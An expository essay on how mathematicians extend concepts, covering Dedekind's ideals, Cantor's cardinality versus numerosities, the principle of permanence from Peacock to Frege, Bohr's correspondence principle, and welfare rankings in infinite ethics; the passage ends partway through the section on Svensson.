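A good reason for the choice is that the product property makes factorisation unique. Suppose a number has two factorisations into irreducibles and the factors in one of them are all prime. The first prime divides the product of the factors in the other list, so it divides one of them. That factor can't be split, so the two are equal, apart perhaps from a minus sign. We can cancel them and repeat the argument until no factors are left. If the factors are merely irreducible, the first step can fail, because an irreducible may divide a product without dividing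 any of its factors. Every number in the √−5 system other than 0, 1 and −1 can be factored into irreducibles, because the norms get smaller each time we split a number, but there may be several ways to do it.

Unique factorisation matters because mathematicians rely on it to solve equations. *Metaphysics and methodology in Dedekind's theory of ideals* (Avigad, 2021) gives the example of Euler's search for whole numbers x for which x² + 2 is a cube. Euler factored the expression as (x + √−2)(x − √−2) and argued that the two factors have no common factor, so each must be a cube. This leads to x = 5 or −5, for which x² + 2 = 27 = 3³. Euler's inference that each factor is a cube is sound because factorisation is unique for the numbers a + b√−2.

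With √−5, similar reasoning fails. The numbers 2 + √−5 and 2 − √−5 have no common factor, and their product is 9, which is a square. But neither is a square or minus a square, because the number being squared would have norm 3, and no number a + b√−5 with integers a and b has norm 3.

### Kummer's ideal numbers and Dedekind's ideals

In the 1840s the German mathematician Ernst Kummer restored unique factorisation by supposing that some irreducible numbers have hidden factors. He worked with numbers built from roots of 1, but Avigad applies the idea to the factors of 6. We need three "ideal" primes, α, β and γ:

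- 2 corresponds to α × α.
- 3 corresponds to β × γ.
- 1 + √−5 corresponds to α × β.
- 1 − √−5 corresponds to α × γ.

Both factorisations of 6 are then ways of grouping α × α × β × γ, just as 4 × 9 and 6 × 6 are ways of grouping 2 × 2 × 3 × 3.

The system contains no number α, because α would need norm 2 and no number in the system has that norm. Kummer defined only what it means for an ordinary number to be divisible by an ideal prime. A number a + b√−5 is divisible by α exactly when a + b is even. This definition has the product property. The coefficients of (a + b√−5)(c + d√−5) add up to ac − 5bd + ad + bc, which differs from (a + b)(c + d) by 6bd, an even number. So the product is divisible by α only if one of its factors is. Divisibility by γ requires that 3 divide a + b, and the same calculation works because 3 also divides 6bd. Divisibility by β requires that 3 divide a − b.

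Dedekind thought Kummer's method was legitimate but risky. He wrote in 1877 that Kummer's ideal number "is never defined in its own right" and that talking about products of such numbers could lead to hasty conclusions. He wanted to replace the ideal number with something that actually exists, so he used the set of all ordinary numbers that pass the test. In his theory, α is the set of all a + b√−5 for which a + b is even.

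Dedekind called such a set an ideal. An ideal is a non-empty set of numbers in the system that contains the sum of any two of its members and every multiple of each member. To multiply two ideals, we multiply members of one by members of the other and take all sums of these products.

For example, α contains 2 and 1 + √−5, and every other member is a sum of multiples of these two. Multiplying each of the two by itself and by the other gives 4, −4 + 2√−5 and 2 + 2√−5. All three are multiples of 2, so every member of α × α is too. The number 2 is also a member, because (2 + 2√−5) − (−4 + 2√−5) − 4 = 2. So α × α is the set of multiples of 2.

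A prime ideal is an ideal that contains a product only if it contains at least one of the factors, excluding the ideal that contains every number. Gibbons's two textbooks agree on this definition. It also helps explain the name, because the multiples of a non-zero number form a prime ideal exactly when that number has the product property. Although 2 is irreducible here, its multiples do not form a prime ideal.

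In the √−5 system, every ideal is a product of prime ideals in exactly one way, ignoring order. The exceptions are the set containing only zero and the set containing every number in the system. Like the geometers who added points at infinity, Dedekind preserved a law by changing the objects it applies to, in his case from numbers to ideals.

This only works if we start with the right number system. Among the numbers a + b√−3, we have 4 = 2 × 2 = (1 + √−3)(1 − √−3), and Avigad notes that this system does not allow a theory of unique divisibility. Dedekind's definition of an integer therefore also includes (1 + √−3)/2. Multiplying this by (1 − √−3)/2 gives 1, so both divide every integer in the larger system and we can ignore them as factors, like −1. Then 1 + √−3 is 2 times a factor we ignore, and the two factorisations of 4 count as the same. The numbers a + b√−5 already include all the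 integers of that kind under Dedekind's definition, so he had no more of them to add and needed ideals instead.

### Galileo's squares

If every guest at a dinner has a chair and no chair is empty, there are as many guests as chairs. If we take one chair away, somebody has to stand, however the guests rearrange themselves. This example illustrates how two principles about size agree for finite collections. The matching principle is that two collections have the same size exactly when we can pair off their members with none left over. The part–whole principle is that a collection is larger than any part that leaves out at least one of its members.

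In *Two New Sciences* (1638), Galileo showed that two ways of comparing size conflict for infinite collections. The whole numbers seem to outnumber the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, because they include all the squares as well as 2, 3, 5 and many others. But we can pair every whole number with its square, with nothing left over on either side, which suggests that the two collections are the same size. Galileo refused to extend the concept of relative size to infinite quantities, concluding that "equal", "greater" and "less" do not apply to them.

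Others had been less cautious. *Measuring the Size of Infinite Collections of Natural Numbers* (Mancosu, 2009) traces the idea that infinite collections of numbers differ in size back to the ninth-century mathematician Thabit ibn Qurra, who held that the even numbers are half of all numbers because one of every two consecutive numbers is even.

The Bohemian philosopher Bernard Bolzano knew that an infinite collection can be paired one-to-one with a part of itself, but denied that this made the two equal in size. *Sums, Numbers and Infinity* (Bellomo 2022) recounts that he argued this in *Paradoxes of the Infinite*, which a student published in 1851, after Bolzano's death. Some historians believe he changed his mind in an 1848 letter, in which he withdrew an earlier claim that there are infinitely more whole numbers than squares. Mancosu allows that he may have done so for collections of numbers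 but finds it implausible for his geometry.

Cantor made the opposite choice. He kept the matching principle and weakened the part–whole principle, so that a part is never larger than the whole but may be the same size. This notion of size is called cardinality. The whole numbers, the squares and the fractions all have the same cardinality, which Cantor called ℵ₀ (aleph-null), while the real numbers have a larger one. Cantor still distinguished the whole numbers from the even numbers, writing that the whole numbers have "more reality" but the same cardinal number.

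### Gödel's argument

In 1947 the logician Kurt Gödel argued that Cantor's extension was the only possible one. Whatever "number" means for infinite collections, he wrote, we certainly want the number of objects to stay the same when we change only their properties or relations, such as their colours or positions. If we can pair off the members of collections A and B, we could, at least in theory, change each member of A until it was just like its partner in B. A would then be indistinguishable from B, so the two must have had the same number of members all along. Gödel concluded that there is "hardly any choice left but to accept Cantor's definition".

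Nobody would object to the premise for finite collections, since ten apples are still ten apples after we repaint and rearrange them. The argument is persuasive, but it supports the matching principle without showing what is wrong with the part–whole principle, which is also very intuitive. Parker (2017), in *Gödel's Argument for Cantorian Cardinality*, argues that the premises are not compelling enough to discredit the intuitions behind the part–whole principle. He also argues that a conclusion about physical objects does not carry over to all sets, because we can't alter numbers the way we can repaint apples.

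### Numerosities

An alternative theory makes a stronger case against Gödel than these objections do. In 2003 Vieri Benci and Mauro Di Nasso published a theory of numerosities, which are sizes that obey the part–whole principle. To find the numerosity of a collection of whole numbers, we count how many of its members we have met by the time we reach 0, 1, 2 and so on:

| Numbers up to | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
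|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All whole numbers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Even numbers (from 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Odd numbers | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

There are more whole numbers than even numbers in every column from 1 onwards, so the whole numbers have the larger numerosity. There is one more even number than odd numbers in every even column, but equally many of each in every odd column. To compare them, we need a rule for deciding which columns matter.

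Benci and Di Nasso used an ultrafilter, which classifies every set of columns as decisive or not. For any set, either it or its complement is decisive, but not both. Any set that contains a decisive set is decisive, and so is the overlap of two decisive sets. No finite set is decisive. A collection is smaller than another if its count is lower throughout some decisive set of columns. This guarantees the part–whole principle. Once we reach a number that belongs to the whole but not to the part, the whole stays ahead in all later columns. Those columns form a decisive set because they leave out only finitely many.

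Benci and Di Nasso needed a selective ultrafilter, a special kind, for their full theory. The standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor disprove that one exists. If one does, numerosities obey all the usual algebraic laws of addition and multiplication. Adding one new member to a set always increases its numerosity, whereas for cardinal numbers ℵ₀ + 1 = ℵ₀.

Mancosu uses the theory to show that Gödel's premise already assumes Cantor's answer. Suppose we keep the even numbers but rearrange them, with 0 in column 0, 2 in column 1, 4 in column 2 and so on. The counts become 1, 2, 3, 4, just like those for all whole numbers. We changed only the arrangement, but the numerosity increased. Someone who counts this way therefore has a principled reason to reject Gödel's premise for infinite collections while accepting it for finite ones. Meir Buzaglo, whose general theory of concept expansion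 covers such cases, likewise held that other constraints, at least as natural as Gödel's, lead to a different definition of number.

### Parker's reply

Numerosities depend on arrangement, which is also their main weakness. Parker argues in *Set Size and the Part-Whole Principle* (2013) that part–whole theories must either leave simple comparisons undecided or decide them arbitrarily, though he does not claim that the theories are false.

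Consider these three collections:

- E = {0, 2, 4, …}
- O = {1, 3, 5, …}
- E′ = {2, 4, 6, …}

Adding 1 to each number turns E into O, and adding 1 again turns O into E′, so we would expect E to compare with O as O compares with E′. By the part–whole principle, E is larger than E′, which is E without 0. If E and O were equal, and O and E′ were equal, then E and E′ would be equal. If each collection were smaller than the next, E would be smaller than E′. If each were larger than the next, the size of O would lie strictly between two sizes that differ by a single member. None of these is possible, so we have to treat the two pairs differently.

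With numerosities, this choice depends on the ultrafilter. If the even columns are decisive, E has one member more than O, and O equals E′. If the odd columns are decisive, E equals O, and O has one member more than E′. The ultrafilter also determines whether the number of whole numbers is odd or even. Extra axioms could settle such questions, but Parker sees no good reason to prefer an axiom that makes E equal to O over one that makes O equal to E′.

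For points in space the problem is worse. If we mark a point on a circle, then another one radian further round, and continue for ever, no point repeats, because a full turn is 2π radians and π is irrational. Rotating the whole pattern by one radian moves each point onto the next, which leaves the same pattern without its first point. Rotating it by 710 radians removes the first 710 points. But 710 radians is almost exactly 113 full turns, so a rotation of about 0.0035 degrees gives the same result. On any part–whole theory, this tiny rotation makes the collection smaller by 710 points, and the reverse rotation makes it larger by 710.

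Cantor's theory also leaves questions about size open. The usual axioms do not settle the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no collection is larger than the whole numbers but smaller than the real numbers. Parker answers that we at least know equal cardinality means that a matching exists, even though the axioms don't settle which matchings exist. With numerosities, we could know every fact about sets and not know whether E equals O, because we would still have to choose an ultrafilter.

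One way to avoid arbitrary choices is to leave the relative size of some collections undefined. Massas (2024), in *A New Way Out of Galileo's Paradox*, proposes removing whatever two collections have in common and comparing the rest. Collection A has at most as many members as collection B if what remains of A is finite and has no more members than what remains of B. There are then fewer squares than whole numbers, as the part–whole principle requires, but the even and odd numbers have no relative size.

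Massas blames the arbitrariness of numerosities on a separate intuition, that collections are larger when their members are packed more densely along the number line. For example, squares seem more plentiful than powers of 2, because the 101st square is 10,000 while the 101st power of 2 has 31 digits. Without that intuition, there is less reason to insist on comparing every pair of collections.

This solves the problem of E, O and E′, since E can't be compared with O, nor O with E′. Shifting two collections together never changes how they compare. But E′ is still smaller than E, although it is only E moved along by two places, and the pattern on the circle would still lose 710 points. Any theory that keeps the part–whole principle for such collections will have this feature. Parker also objects that a partial theory may tell us little beyond which collections are parts of others. Massas has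 removed the arbitrary choices but given up most comparisons between infinite collections.

### Counting and ordering

Mancosu describes three ways to check that a bingo set still has all 90 of its numbered pegs. We can match the pegs with places on the board in any order, put the pegs in numerical order, or make piles of ten and count the piles. All three methods give 90. For infinite collections, the methods correspond to cardinality, Cantor's ordinal numbers and numerosity, which are different concepts.

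Ordinals describe arrangements in which every non-empty part has a first member. The ordinal of 0, 1, 2, 3, … is ω (omega). If we move 0 to the end, we get 1, 2, 3, …, 0. This arrangement has a last member, so it has a different ordinal, ω + 1. The members are the same, so the cardinality is still ℵ₀.

The difference is especially clear with powers. The number 2³ is both the result of doubling 1 three times and the number of strings of three binary digits, from 000 to 111. Either description can be extended to infinite exponents. For ordinals, mathematicians continue the doubling through 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and define 2^ω as the smallest ordinal at least as large as all of these, which is ω. For cardinals, they count strings, so 2^ℵ₀ is the number of infinite strings of 0s and 1s.

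Cantor proved that there are more than ℵ₀ such strings. Given any endless list of them, we can construct a new string that differs from the first string in its first digit, from the second string in its second digit, and so on. The new string is not on the list, so no list is complete. So 2^ℵ₀ is larger than ℵ₀, while an arrangement with ordinal 2^ω has only ℵ₀ members.

We can also describe 2^ω using strings, if we write them from right to left and allow only finitely many 1s. Each string is then a binary numeral, so …000101 stands for 5, and ordering the strings by the numbers they stand for gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The cardinal power also counts strings such as …010101, which have infinitely many 1s and stand for no whole number. With a finite exponent, every string has finitely many 1s, so the two kinds of power agree.

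### One name or two

Mathematicians could easily give the two kinds of prime separate names because the definitions do not conflict. In the number systems considered here, every non-zero prime is irreducible, so the only question is whether an irreducible number is also prime. Mathematicians similarly split the concept of finite number into cardinals and ordinals, and kept both.

The matching and part–whole principles contradict each other for infinite collections, so no single notion of size can satisfy both. Mancosu points out that two notions can coexist, provided nobody claims that both capture the same intuitive idea of size. Cardinality became the standard meaning of size for infinite sets, and numerosity is a consistent but little-used alternative.

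The philosopher Philip Kitcher thought that Cantor's choice was rational and Bolzano's was not, partly because Cantor could extend the laws of arithmetic to infinite numbers. Mancosu replies that numerosities preserve those laws better than cardinals do. He finds another of Kitcher's reasons stronger, that cardinality has been fruitful elsewhere in mathematics. For example, Cantor showed that the solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients have cardinality ℵ₀. The real numbers have a larger cardinality, so in this sense almost none of them are solutions of such equations, although numbers that aren't, such as π, had looked like curiosities.

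Nobody could have learned this from finite collections, just as an image classifier can't learn which of two features matters from pictures in which they always appear together. Comparing the part–whole principle with Cantor's theory may be a little unfair to the principle, since mathematicians had been developing Cantor's theory for about a century before anyone worked out a serious rival.

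## The rule of keeping old laws, and the dispute over it

Cantor could not keep both laws about size for infinite collections, and nothing about finite collections showed which one to give up. The traditional guide to such choices is the principle of permanence, the rule that the old laws should continue to hold. Its supporters disagreed about whether it allows exceptions, and its critics doubted that it could settle anything.

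### Peacock's and Hankel's statements

George Peacock, who taught mathematics at Cambridge, distinguished two kinds of algebra. In arithmetical algebra, letters stand for positive whole numbers, so a − b has meaning only when a is greater than b. In symbolical algebra, letters can stand for anything. Peacock's 1833 principle connects the two through "equivalent forms", which are expressions that are equal whatever values their letters take. He wrote that any equivalent form we can discover in arithmetical algebra "will continue to be an equivalent form" when its letters become fully general.

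Hankel's 1867 version is similar. If two expressions in the general symbols of arithmetic are equal, they should stay equal when the symbols no longer stand for simple magnitudes and the operations take on new meanings.

The equation a(b + c) = ab + ac is true for counting numbers because a rows of b + c dots contain a rows of b dots and a rows of c dots. When a is −1 or b is i, there are no such rows to count. Under the principle, we keep the equation anyway and work out what the products must be, which is how we obtained (−1)(−1) = 1. *Permanence as a Principle of Practice* (Toader, 2021) explains that in symbolical algebra the equation helps to give multiplication its meaning, whereas in arithmetic the meaning of multiplication makes the equation true.

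Both versions protect only equations. "No number is smaller than 1" is true of the counting numbers and false once we add zero, but it is not an equation, so losing it does not violate the principle.

Philip Kelland, a professor in Edinburgh, thought Peacock had carried over too little. He argued that if the new algebra kept the equations of arithmetic without their meaning, nobody could be sure its results would be consistent with arithmetic. This was a reasonable worry in 1843. Mathematicians later dealt with it by building new numbers out of old ones, for example by treating a complex number as a pair of real numbers. Any contradiction in the new system would then also be a contradiction in the old one.

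### Peacock's exceptions

Peacock recognised that some results depend on their letters standing for whole numbers. One is n! = 1 × 2 × 3 × … × n, since the right-hand side has no meaning when n is 1/2. He hoped that the gamma function would preserve the factorial in symbolical algebra. Toader argues that it does not, partly because the integral that defines the function diverges for negative values, and Peacock required that a form not "change its constitution" for particular values. Whether the factorial is an exception to the rule of keeping old laws seems to depend on how we write its law, because the recurrence n! = n · (n−1)! carries over to 1/2 and the product formula does not.

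Leonhard Euler had published a more troublesome example in 1775, the series

(1 − a^m)/(1 − a) + (1 − a^m)(1 − a^(m−1))/(1 − a²) + (1 − a^m)(1 − a^(m−1))(1 − a^(m−2))/(1 − a³) + …

When m is a positive whole number, the sum is m. For m = 2, the first two terms are 1 + a and 1 − a, which add up to 2, and all later terms are zero. But Euler pointed out that the equation fails for other values of m. With m = 1/2 and a = 2, for example, the series adds up to about 0.474 instead of 0.5.

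Peacock replied to Euler in 1830, 1833 and 1845. In his last reply he restricted the principle to results reached by definable operations, and said that no such operation leads from m to this series. He seems to have devised this condition to exclude an awkward case. A remark in his 1833 reply is more helpful. When m is a whole number, the series eventually reaches the factor 1 − a⁰, which is zero and ends it, but when m is a fraction, no factor is ever zero and the series never ends. The equation therefore holds because m is a whole number, and we have no reason to expect it to hold otherwise.

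### Two kinds of conservatism

In 1903 the philosopher Bertrand Russell called the principle "simply a mistake", because we can easily think of operations that lack some of the laws of arithmetic. Quaternions became the standard counterexample. Yet Peacock welcomed quaternions, and Hamilton acknowledged using a method very close to Peacock's.

Toader explains this by reading the principle as deliberative conservatism, which means keeping old laws as far as possible but being willing to give up any of them for stronger reasons. Hamilton gave up the commutative law in this spirit, after trying to keep it. Right after stating his principle, Hankel warned against applying it universally and singled out the commutative law as one he would not assume unconditionally.

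Deliberation can go wrong, as it did for Hankel with irrational numbers such as √2. He thought that a theory of these numbers had to rest on geometry, because defining them by arithmetic alone would mean completing an infinite series of operations, which he considered contradictory. Toader notes that Hankel therefore treated these numbers as a limit to his principle rather than a refutation of it. In 1872, five years after Hankel's book, Cantor and Dedekind both published theories of the kind he had thought impossible.

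Schubert and Alfred Pringsheim wanted a stricter rule. Schubert called his version the principle of no exception, and it led him to deny that quaternions are numbers. Pringsheim preferred the term "transfer principle". In his method, we introduce new signs, some of which stand for numbers we already have. We rewrite the old rules in the new signs, extend them to all the new signs, and then prove that this causes no contradiction. He thought we have "hardly any choice" about this, because calculation would otherwise become completely confused. He used the method to reach the complex numbers but never applied it to quaternions.

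Calculation with quaternions is still coherent, because it follows definite rules, one of which is that ji = −ij. Pringsheim needed a consistent set of rules for coherent calculation, but not necessarily the old ones.

The strict version also involves more choice than it seems to. Schubert's statement of the rule includes defining "greater than" and "less than" for the new numbers, but no ordering of the complex numbers is compatible with their arithmetic. Anyone who accepts complex numbers and rejects quaternions has therefore decided that the commutative law is essential to numbers and the laws of order are not. That may be sensible, but it requires the same kind of weighing that Hamilton did.

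Deliberative conservatism has the opposite weakness of being hard to violate. Hamilton gave up the commutative law and Scheffler the distributive law, and Hankel saw no objection in principle to either. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever drops a law, but it includes no method for comparing the reasons.

We can't avoid the comparison by counting how many laws survive. If we only wanted to preserve equations, we should prefer the bicomplex numbers, which also keep the commutative law of multiplication, to the quaternions. The quaternions are better because we can divide by any nonzero quaternion and the length of a product equals the product of the lengths. Hankel mentions neither property in his statement of the principle.

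### Peano: would fractions be whole numbers?

Schubert's rule also required proving that the same propositions hold for the extended numbers as for the old ones. The Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano replied in 1910 that if everything true of one kind of number is also true of another, the two kinds are identical. So if anyone could give Schubert's proof, fractions would be whole numbers.

Peano was right that extending the whole numbers to fractions means giving up some propositions, such as the one that doubling a number never gives 1. But his objection does not apply to a rule that covers only equations. Every equation in addition and multiplication that holds for all whole numbers also holds for all fractions, including those like 1/2 that are not whole numbers.

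Peano concluded that permanence is a principle "not of logic, but of practice". Toader points out that this does not follow from the objection, because all the formal laws could still hold even if some other propositions did not. Quaternions support Peano's conclusion better, because if we want both division and four coordinates, we cannot keep all the formal laws, and logic does not determine which to drop.

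As a practical rule, permanence saves effort. Peano said that a new calculus should resemble old ones as much as possible, so that students only have to learn the differences. His example was the work of two Italian mathematicians, Cesare Burali-Forti and Roberto Marcolongo, who were trying to replace the many competing vector notations with one close to ordinary algebra. The project failed, and in 1913 the American mathematician Edwin Wilson saw no gain in uniformity from it.

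Peano's rule also has a drawback. Familiar notation makes us expect familiar laws, even where they fail. The notation |A| suggests a triangle inequality that matrices do not obey, and applying the rule √(zw) = √z · √w to negative numbers gives 1 = −1. Keeping old notation saves the most effort when the old laws still hold, or when somebody clearly marks the exceptions.

### Hahn: one rule, two kinds of fraction

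The Austrian mathematician Hans Hahn raised a different objection in a 1919 review of Pringsheim's textbook. He argued that even if we insist on transferring the old rules, they may not determine a single extension.

His example was the step from whole numbers to fractions. We start by treating every fraction whose numerator is a multiple of its denominator as a new sign for a whole number, so 6/3 and 4/2 both stand for 2. For these fractions, b/a equals d/c exactly when bc = ad. If we extend this rule to all fractions, we get the usual result that 1/3 = 2/6, because 1 × 6 = 3 × 2.

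But another rule works just as well for the old cases. It requires that bc = ad and also that b divided by a leave the same remainder as d divided by c. When both fractions stand for whole numbers, both remainders are zero, so the extra requirement makes no difference. For 1/3 and 2/6, however, the remainders are 1 and 2, so extending this rule would make them different numbers.

Hahn therefore added the condition that multiplying different numbers by the same number must give different results. Let x be 1/3 and y be 2/6, so that 3x = 1 and 6y = 2. Then 6x = 2 × 3x = 2 = 6y. By Hahn's condition, x and y must be equal, and this excludes the rule about remainders.

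The objection works against Pringsheim, who thought we had hardly any choice. It is weaker against the general idea of keeping old properties, because Hahn's condition is itself an old property. Among positive whole numbers, 6x = 6y only if x = y. The usual statements of permanence leave this out because they cover only equations that hold for all values. Hahn in effect added it to the list of properties to preserve, as we did when we required 2^x to increase with x.

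### Frege: definitions must cover every case

The German logician Gottlob Frege objected to the whole practice of extending definitions. He accused Hankel and Schubert of confusing numbers with the signs for them, as if writing "−1" on paper could create a negative number. Toader considers this reading unfair, at least to Hankel, who required that his formal systems be interpretable.

Frege raised a deeper objection in the second volume of his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1903). He held that a proper definition of a concept must settle, for every object, whether the concept applies to it. He therefore rejected defining a sign such as "+" for whole numbers and then defining it again for fractions and other numbers. If we can still extend the concept of number, nothing we prove about all numbers is secure. For example, exactly one counting number has the square 4, but after we add the negative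 numbers there are two, so a theorem seems to have become false.

We can answer part of this objection by naming the domain. "Exactly one counting number has the square 4" was true before anyone accepted negative numbers and is still true. Frege was right that a theorem about "all numbers" is ambiguous until we say which numbers we mean, and mathematicians now usually specify this.

Frege's demand that a definition cover everything from the start is harder to accept. In 1843 Hamilton could not have defined multiplication for octonions, because nobody had thought of them yet. We could satisfy Frege by giving every undefined expression an arbitrary value, as the proof checker Lean does when it sets 1/0 to 0. That would make the definition complete, but it wouldn't help us choose a good value.

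Meir Buzaglo similarly complains in *Epilogue* (2001) that the logic Frege founded forces us to call a developed concept either identical to the old one or completely different from it. Neither seems right for multiplication, which kept all its old products and gained new ones. However, modern logic can describe such intermediate relations between an old system and a new one, even if it does not settle whether to call them the same concept.

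### Tests for a good extension

Bellomo uses modern logic to compare two tests for a good extension. One comes from Dedekind's 1854 lecture, in which he argued that the laws characteristic of a concept should hold generally. In Bellomo's version, the new system must contain the old one, keep its operations unchanged on the old objects, and obey every general law of the old system that we can build from equations without "not".

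The result depends on which symbols we allow in those laws. If we included "less than or equal to", the whole numbers from 0 upwards would obey the law that 0 ≤ x for every x. Negative numbers violate this law, so they would fail the test. Bellomo therefore leaves order out of the allowed symbols.

The other test comes from Manders, who thought that the principle of permanence was too vague about which properties should be kept. His test is whether a system is existentially closed, meaning that it already contains a solution to every finite set of equations and inequations (statements that two things are not equal) that has a solution in some larger system of the same kind. The complex numbers are existentially closed as a field, but the real numbers are not, because x² = −1 has no real solution but has a complex one.

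The benefit is that we no longer have to treat some cases separately. For example, x² + bx + c = 0 has a real solution only if b² is at least 4c, but it always has a complex solution.

| Extension | Dedekind's test | Manders's test |
|---|---|---|
| Rational numbers to real numbers | passes | fails |
| Real numbers to complex numbers | passes | passes |
| Real numbers to a system with infinitesimals | passes | fails |
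| Complex numbers to quaternions | fails | no clear answer |

The complex numbers pass both tests, but neither test matches mathematicians' judgements everywhere. The real numbers fail Manders's test, although calculus depends on them. Bellomo suggests in reply that the real numbers are valuable because they have no gaps, which is not the kind of property Manders's test can detect. Quaternions fail Dedekind's test because they break the commutative law, which is an equation. Yet Dedekind wrote in 1885 that quaternions had a real claim to be new numbers, though he thought they were useful only in a small field. The bicomplex numbers, however, pass his test.

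Before we can apply Manders's test, we also have to decide whether we care about order, because "systems of the same kind" could mean fields or ordered fields. The real numbers are already existentially closed as an ordered field, and no ordered field contains a square root of −1. So if we choose ordered fields, the test gives no reason to go on to the complex numbers.

Bellomo sees another difference that the table does not show. For Dedekind, a good extension preserves what is essential to the concept. Manders thinks we may reasonably give up properties that had seemed essential after we extend a domain. The history of numbers supports Manders here, because many people had thought it essential that numbers can be arranged by size, and mathematicians gave up that property when they extended the number system.

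The philosopher Jamie Tappenden puts more weight on fruitfulness, or how much a definition helps mathematicians to explain and prove. For example, defining "prime" by the product property supports a theory of unique factorisation, while the school definition does not. Fruitfulness is hard to rely on because we often recognise it only afterwards. Manders hoped to show that fruitfulness is more than a historical accident by tying it to a property we can check. Infinitesimals count against his proposal, because they fail his test even though mathematicians value them for giving simpler proofs.

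Buzaglo (2001) treats the stretching of concepts as normative, meaning that some ways to continue are better than others. His central cases are forced extensions, such as 2⁰ = 1. Someone who keeps the law of exponents but answers 0 has made a mistake.

Cantor's infinite numbers fit this account less well, because the laws for finite numbers support the part–whole principle as strongly as the matching principle he chose. A logic of forced extensions can describe what Cantor did after making that choice, but it probably could not have derived the choice itself.

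### Extending a concept or forming a new one

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that a mathematical proof often determines a concept rather than reporting a fact about an existing one. Once we accept the proof, we use its result as a standard. If someone adds 200 and 200 and gets 390, we conclude that the person has miscalculated, not that addition has given an unusual result. Similarly, before mathematicians extended multiplication to negative numbers, there was no rule for 5 × (−2) and so no wrong answer, but now anyone who answers 10 has made a mistake.

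Wheeler separates proofs that form a concept from those that extend one. The proof that the angles of a triangle add up to 180° extends the concept of a triangle. People could already measure the angles, so they could ask for their sum before the proof existed. Cantor's proof that no list contains all the real numbers formed a new concept. Before the proof, Wheeler argues, it was not clear what it would mean for a collection to be too large to list.

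Triangles on a sphere are a less clear case. A path that runs from the North Pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way round the Earth along the equator, and back to the pole has three sides and three right angles, which add up to 270°. Wheeler calls the spherical triangle an extension because we understand it through our idea of a flat one, but concedes that a geometer who knew only flat triangles could not have answered questions about it.

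Wheeler therefore has two signs that a concept is being extended: the new concept depends on an old one, and people could already ask the question. These signs can conflict. Multiplication by negative numbers clearly depends on ordinary multiplication, but "What is 5 × (−2)?" had no definite meaning beforehand. Wheeler accepts that the boundary between an extension and a new concept can be blurred. The distinction may matter less than it seems, because either way we still have to decide which laws the result should obey.

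### Bohr's correspondence principle

Physicists faced this decision in the early twentieth century, when experiments showed that classical physics failed for atoms. In classical physics, an electron circling a nucleus gives off light at the frequency of its orbit. In the model that Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed in 1913, the electron can occupy only certain states, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives off light when it jumps from one to another.

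For low-numbered states, the two theories disagree badly. In Bohr's model of hydrogen, a jump from state 2 to state 1 produces light at three times the frequency of the orbit in state 2. But for a jump from state 100 to state 99, the light's frequency is only about 1.5 per cent higher than the frequency of the orbit in state 100, and the difference keeps shrinking for higher states. Bohr used this agreement as a guide to the low-numbered states, assuming that even there the electron's classical motion indicates which jumps are possible. This assumption is an early form of his correspondence principle.

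Toader (2024) answers no to the title question of *Is Bohr's Correspondence Principle just Hankel's Principle of Permanence?*, but argues that Bohr understood part of his principle through Hankel's. Quantum mechanics, which physicists developed from 1925, keeps the main equations of classical mechanics in their old form, but position and momentum no longer commute. The order in which they are multiplied changes the result, and the difference is proportional to Planck's constant, a very small number. If the constant were zero, the classical theory would return. Like Hamilton, the physicists kept most of the old laws and gave up the commutative law of multiplication.

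The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who attended Bohr's seminars between 1949 and 1952, recalled that Bohr described how √2 had led people to extend the concept of number. Bohr mentioned Hankel and said that physicists had followed Hankel's principle in moving from classical to quantum mechanics. The evidence that Hankel directly influenced Bohr is weak, since Feyerabend published this memory in 1995 and Toader found no mention of Hankel in Bohr's published work. But Feyerabend had already reported the comparison in 1962, crediting it to Bohr's assistant Aage Petersen.

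After mathematicians extended multiplication, 5 × 3 was still exactly 15. Quantum mechanics, by contrast, corrects classical physics even where the older theory works well, though usually by too little to notice, so physicists required the two theories to agree only approximately in familiar cases. Physicists also had evidence that Hamilton and Scheffler lacked, because experiments could show whether a theory without the commutative law made better predictions.

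Bohr was more conservative about language than about laws. He insisted that physicists must always describe experimental results in classical terms. Feyerabend and the physicist David Bohm objected that people might develop another language that served at least as well. Toader thinks the objection is justified, and that Bohr departed from Peacock and Hankel on this point. Peacock and Hankel wanted it to be possible to interpret the new mathematics in the old terms, but did not require anyone to do so.

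## Total welfare in infinite worlds: extending a value by stated conditions

Economists and philosophers have tried to extend a value, total welfare, by the mathematicians' method of listing the properties it should keep and then finding out what has them. Suppose a number measures how good each person's life is. In a world with finitely many people, we can add up these numbers, and utilitarians hold that a world with a higher total is better. Infinite ethics deals with worlds with infinitely many people, where the sum may be infinite or may not exist.

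We may live in such a world. Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, points out that the observable universe seems to have zero curvature, which is consistent with an infinite space. According to the theory of eternal inflation, space forms new regions without end, and infinitely many of them could support life.

If infinitely many people have welfare 1, total welfare is infinite whether we cure a million people or let them die, so the ordinary total can't be used to rank the two outcomes. Bostrom warns in *Infinite Ethics* (2011) that theories which add up value therefore seem to imply that it is "always ethically indifferent what you do".

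### Two conditions that conflict

Ranking finite worlds by total welfare satisfies two conditions. Under the Pareto condition, one world is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for no one. Under anonymity, swapping who has which level of welfare does not change a world's rank.

Suppose an infinite world has one person for each integer. Everyone with a positive number has welfare 1, and everyone else has 0. By Pareto, raising person 0 from 0 to 1 makes the world better. But each person in the new world has the welfare that the next person up had in the old one. Person 0 has what person 1 had, person −1 has what person 0 had, and so on. The new world is a rearrangement of the old one, so by anonymity the two are equally good. This is the conflict between the part–whole and matching principles again, with people at level 1 in place of numbers.

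An obvious repair is finite anonymity, which requires indifference only to rearrangements that move finitely many people. Every rearrangement of a finite world meets this condition, so finite anonymity requires everything that anonymity did in finite worlds. It does not apply to the shift that caused the problem, because that shift moves everyone in an infinite world.

### Svensson's ordering

With this repair, the conditions are consistent. Svensson (1980), in *Equity Among Generations*, proved that a complete ranking of infinite worlds can satisfy both Pareto and finite anonymity. "Complete" means that for any two worlds, either one is better or they are equally good.

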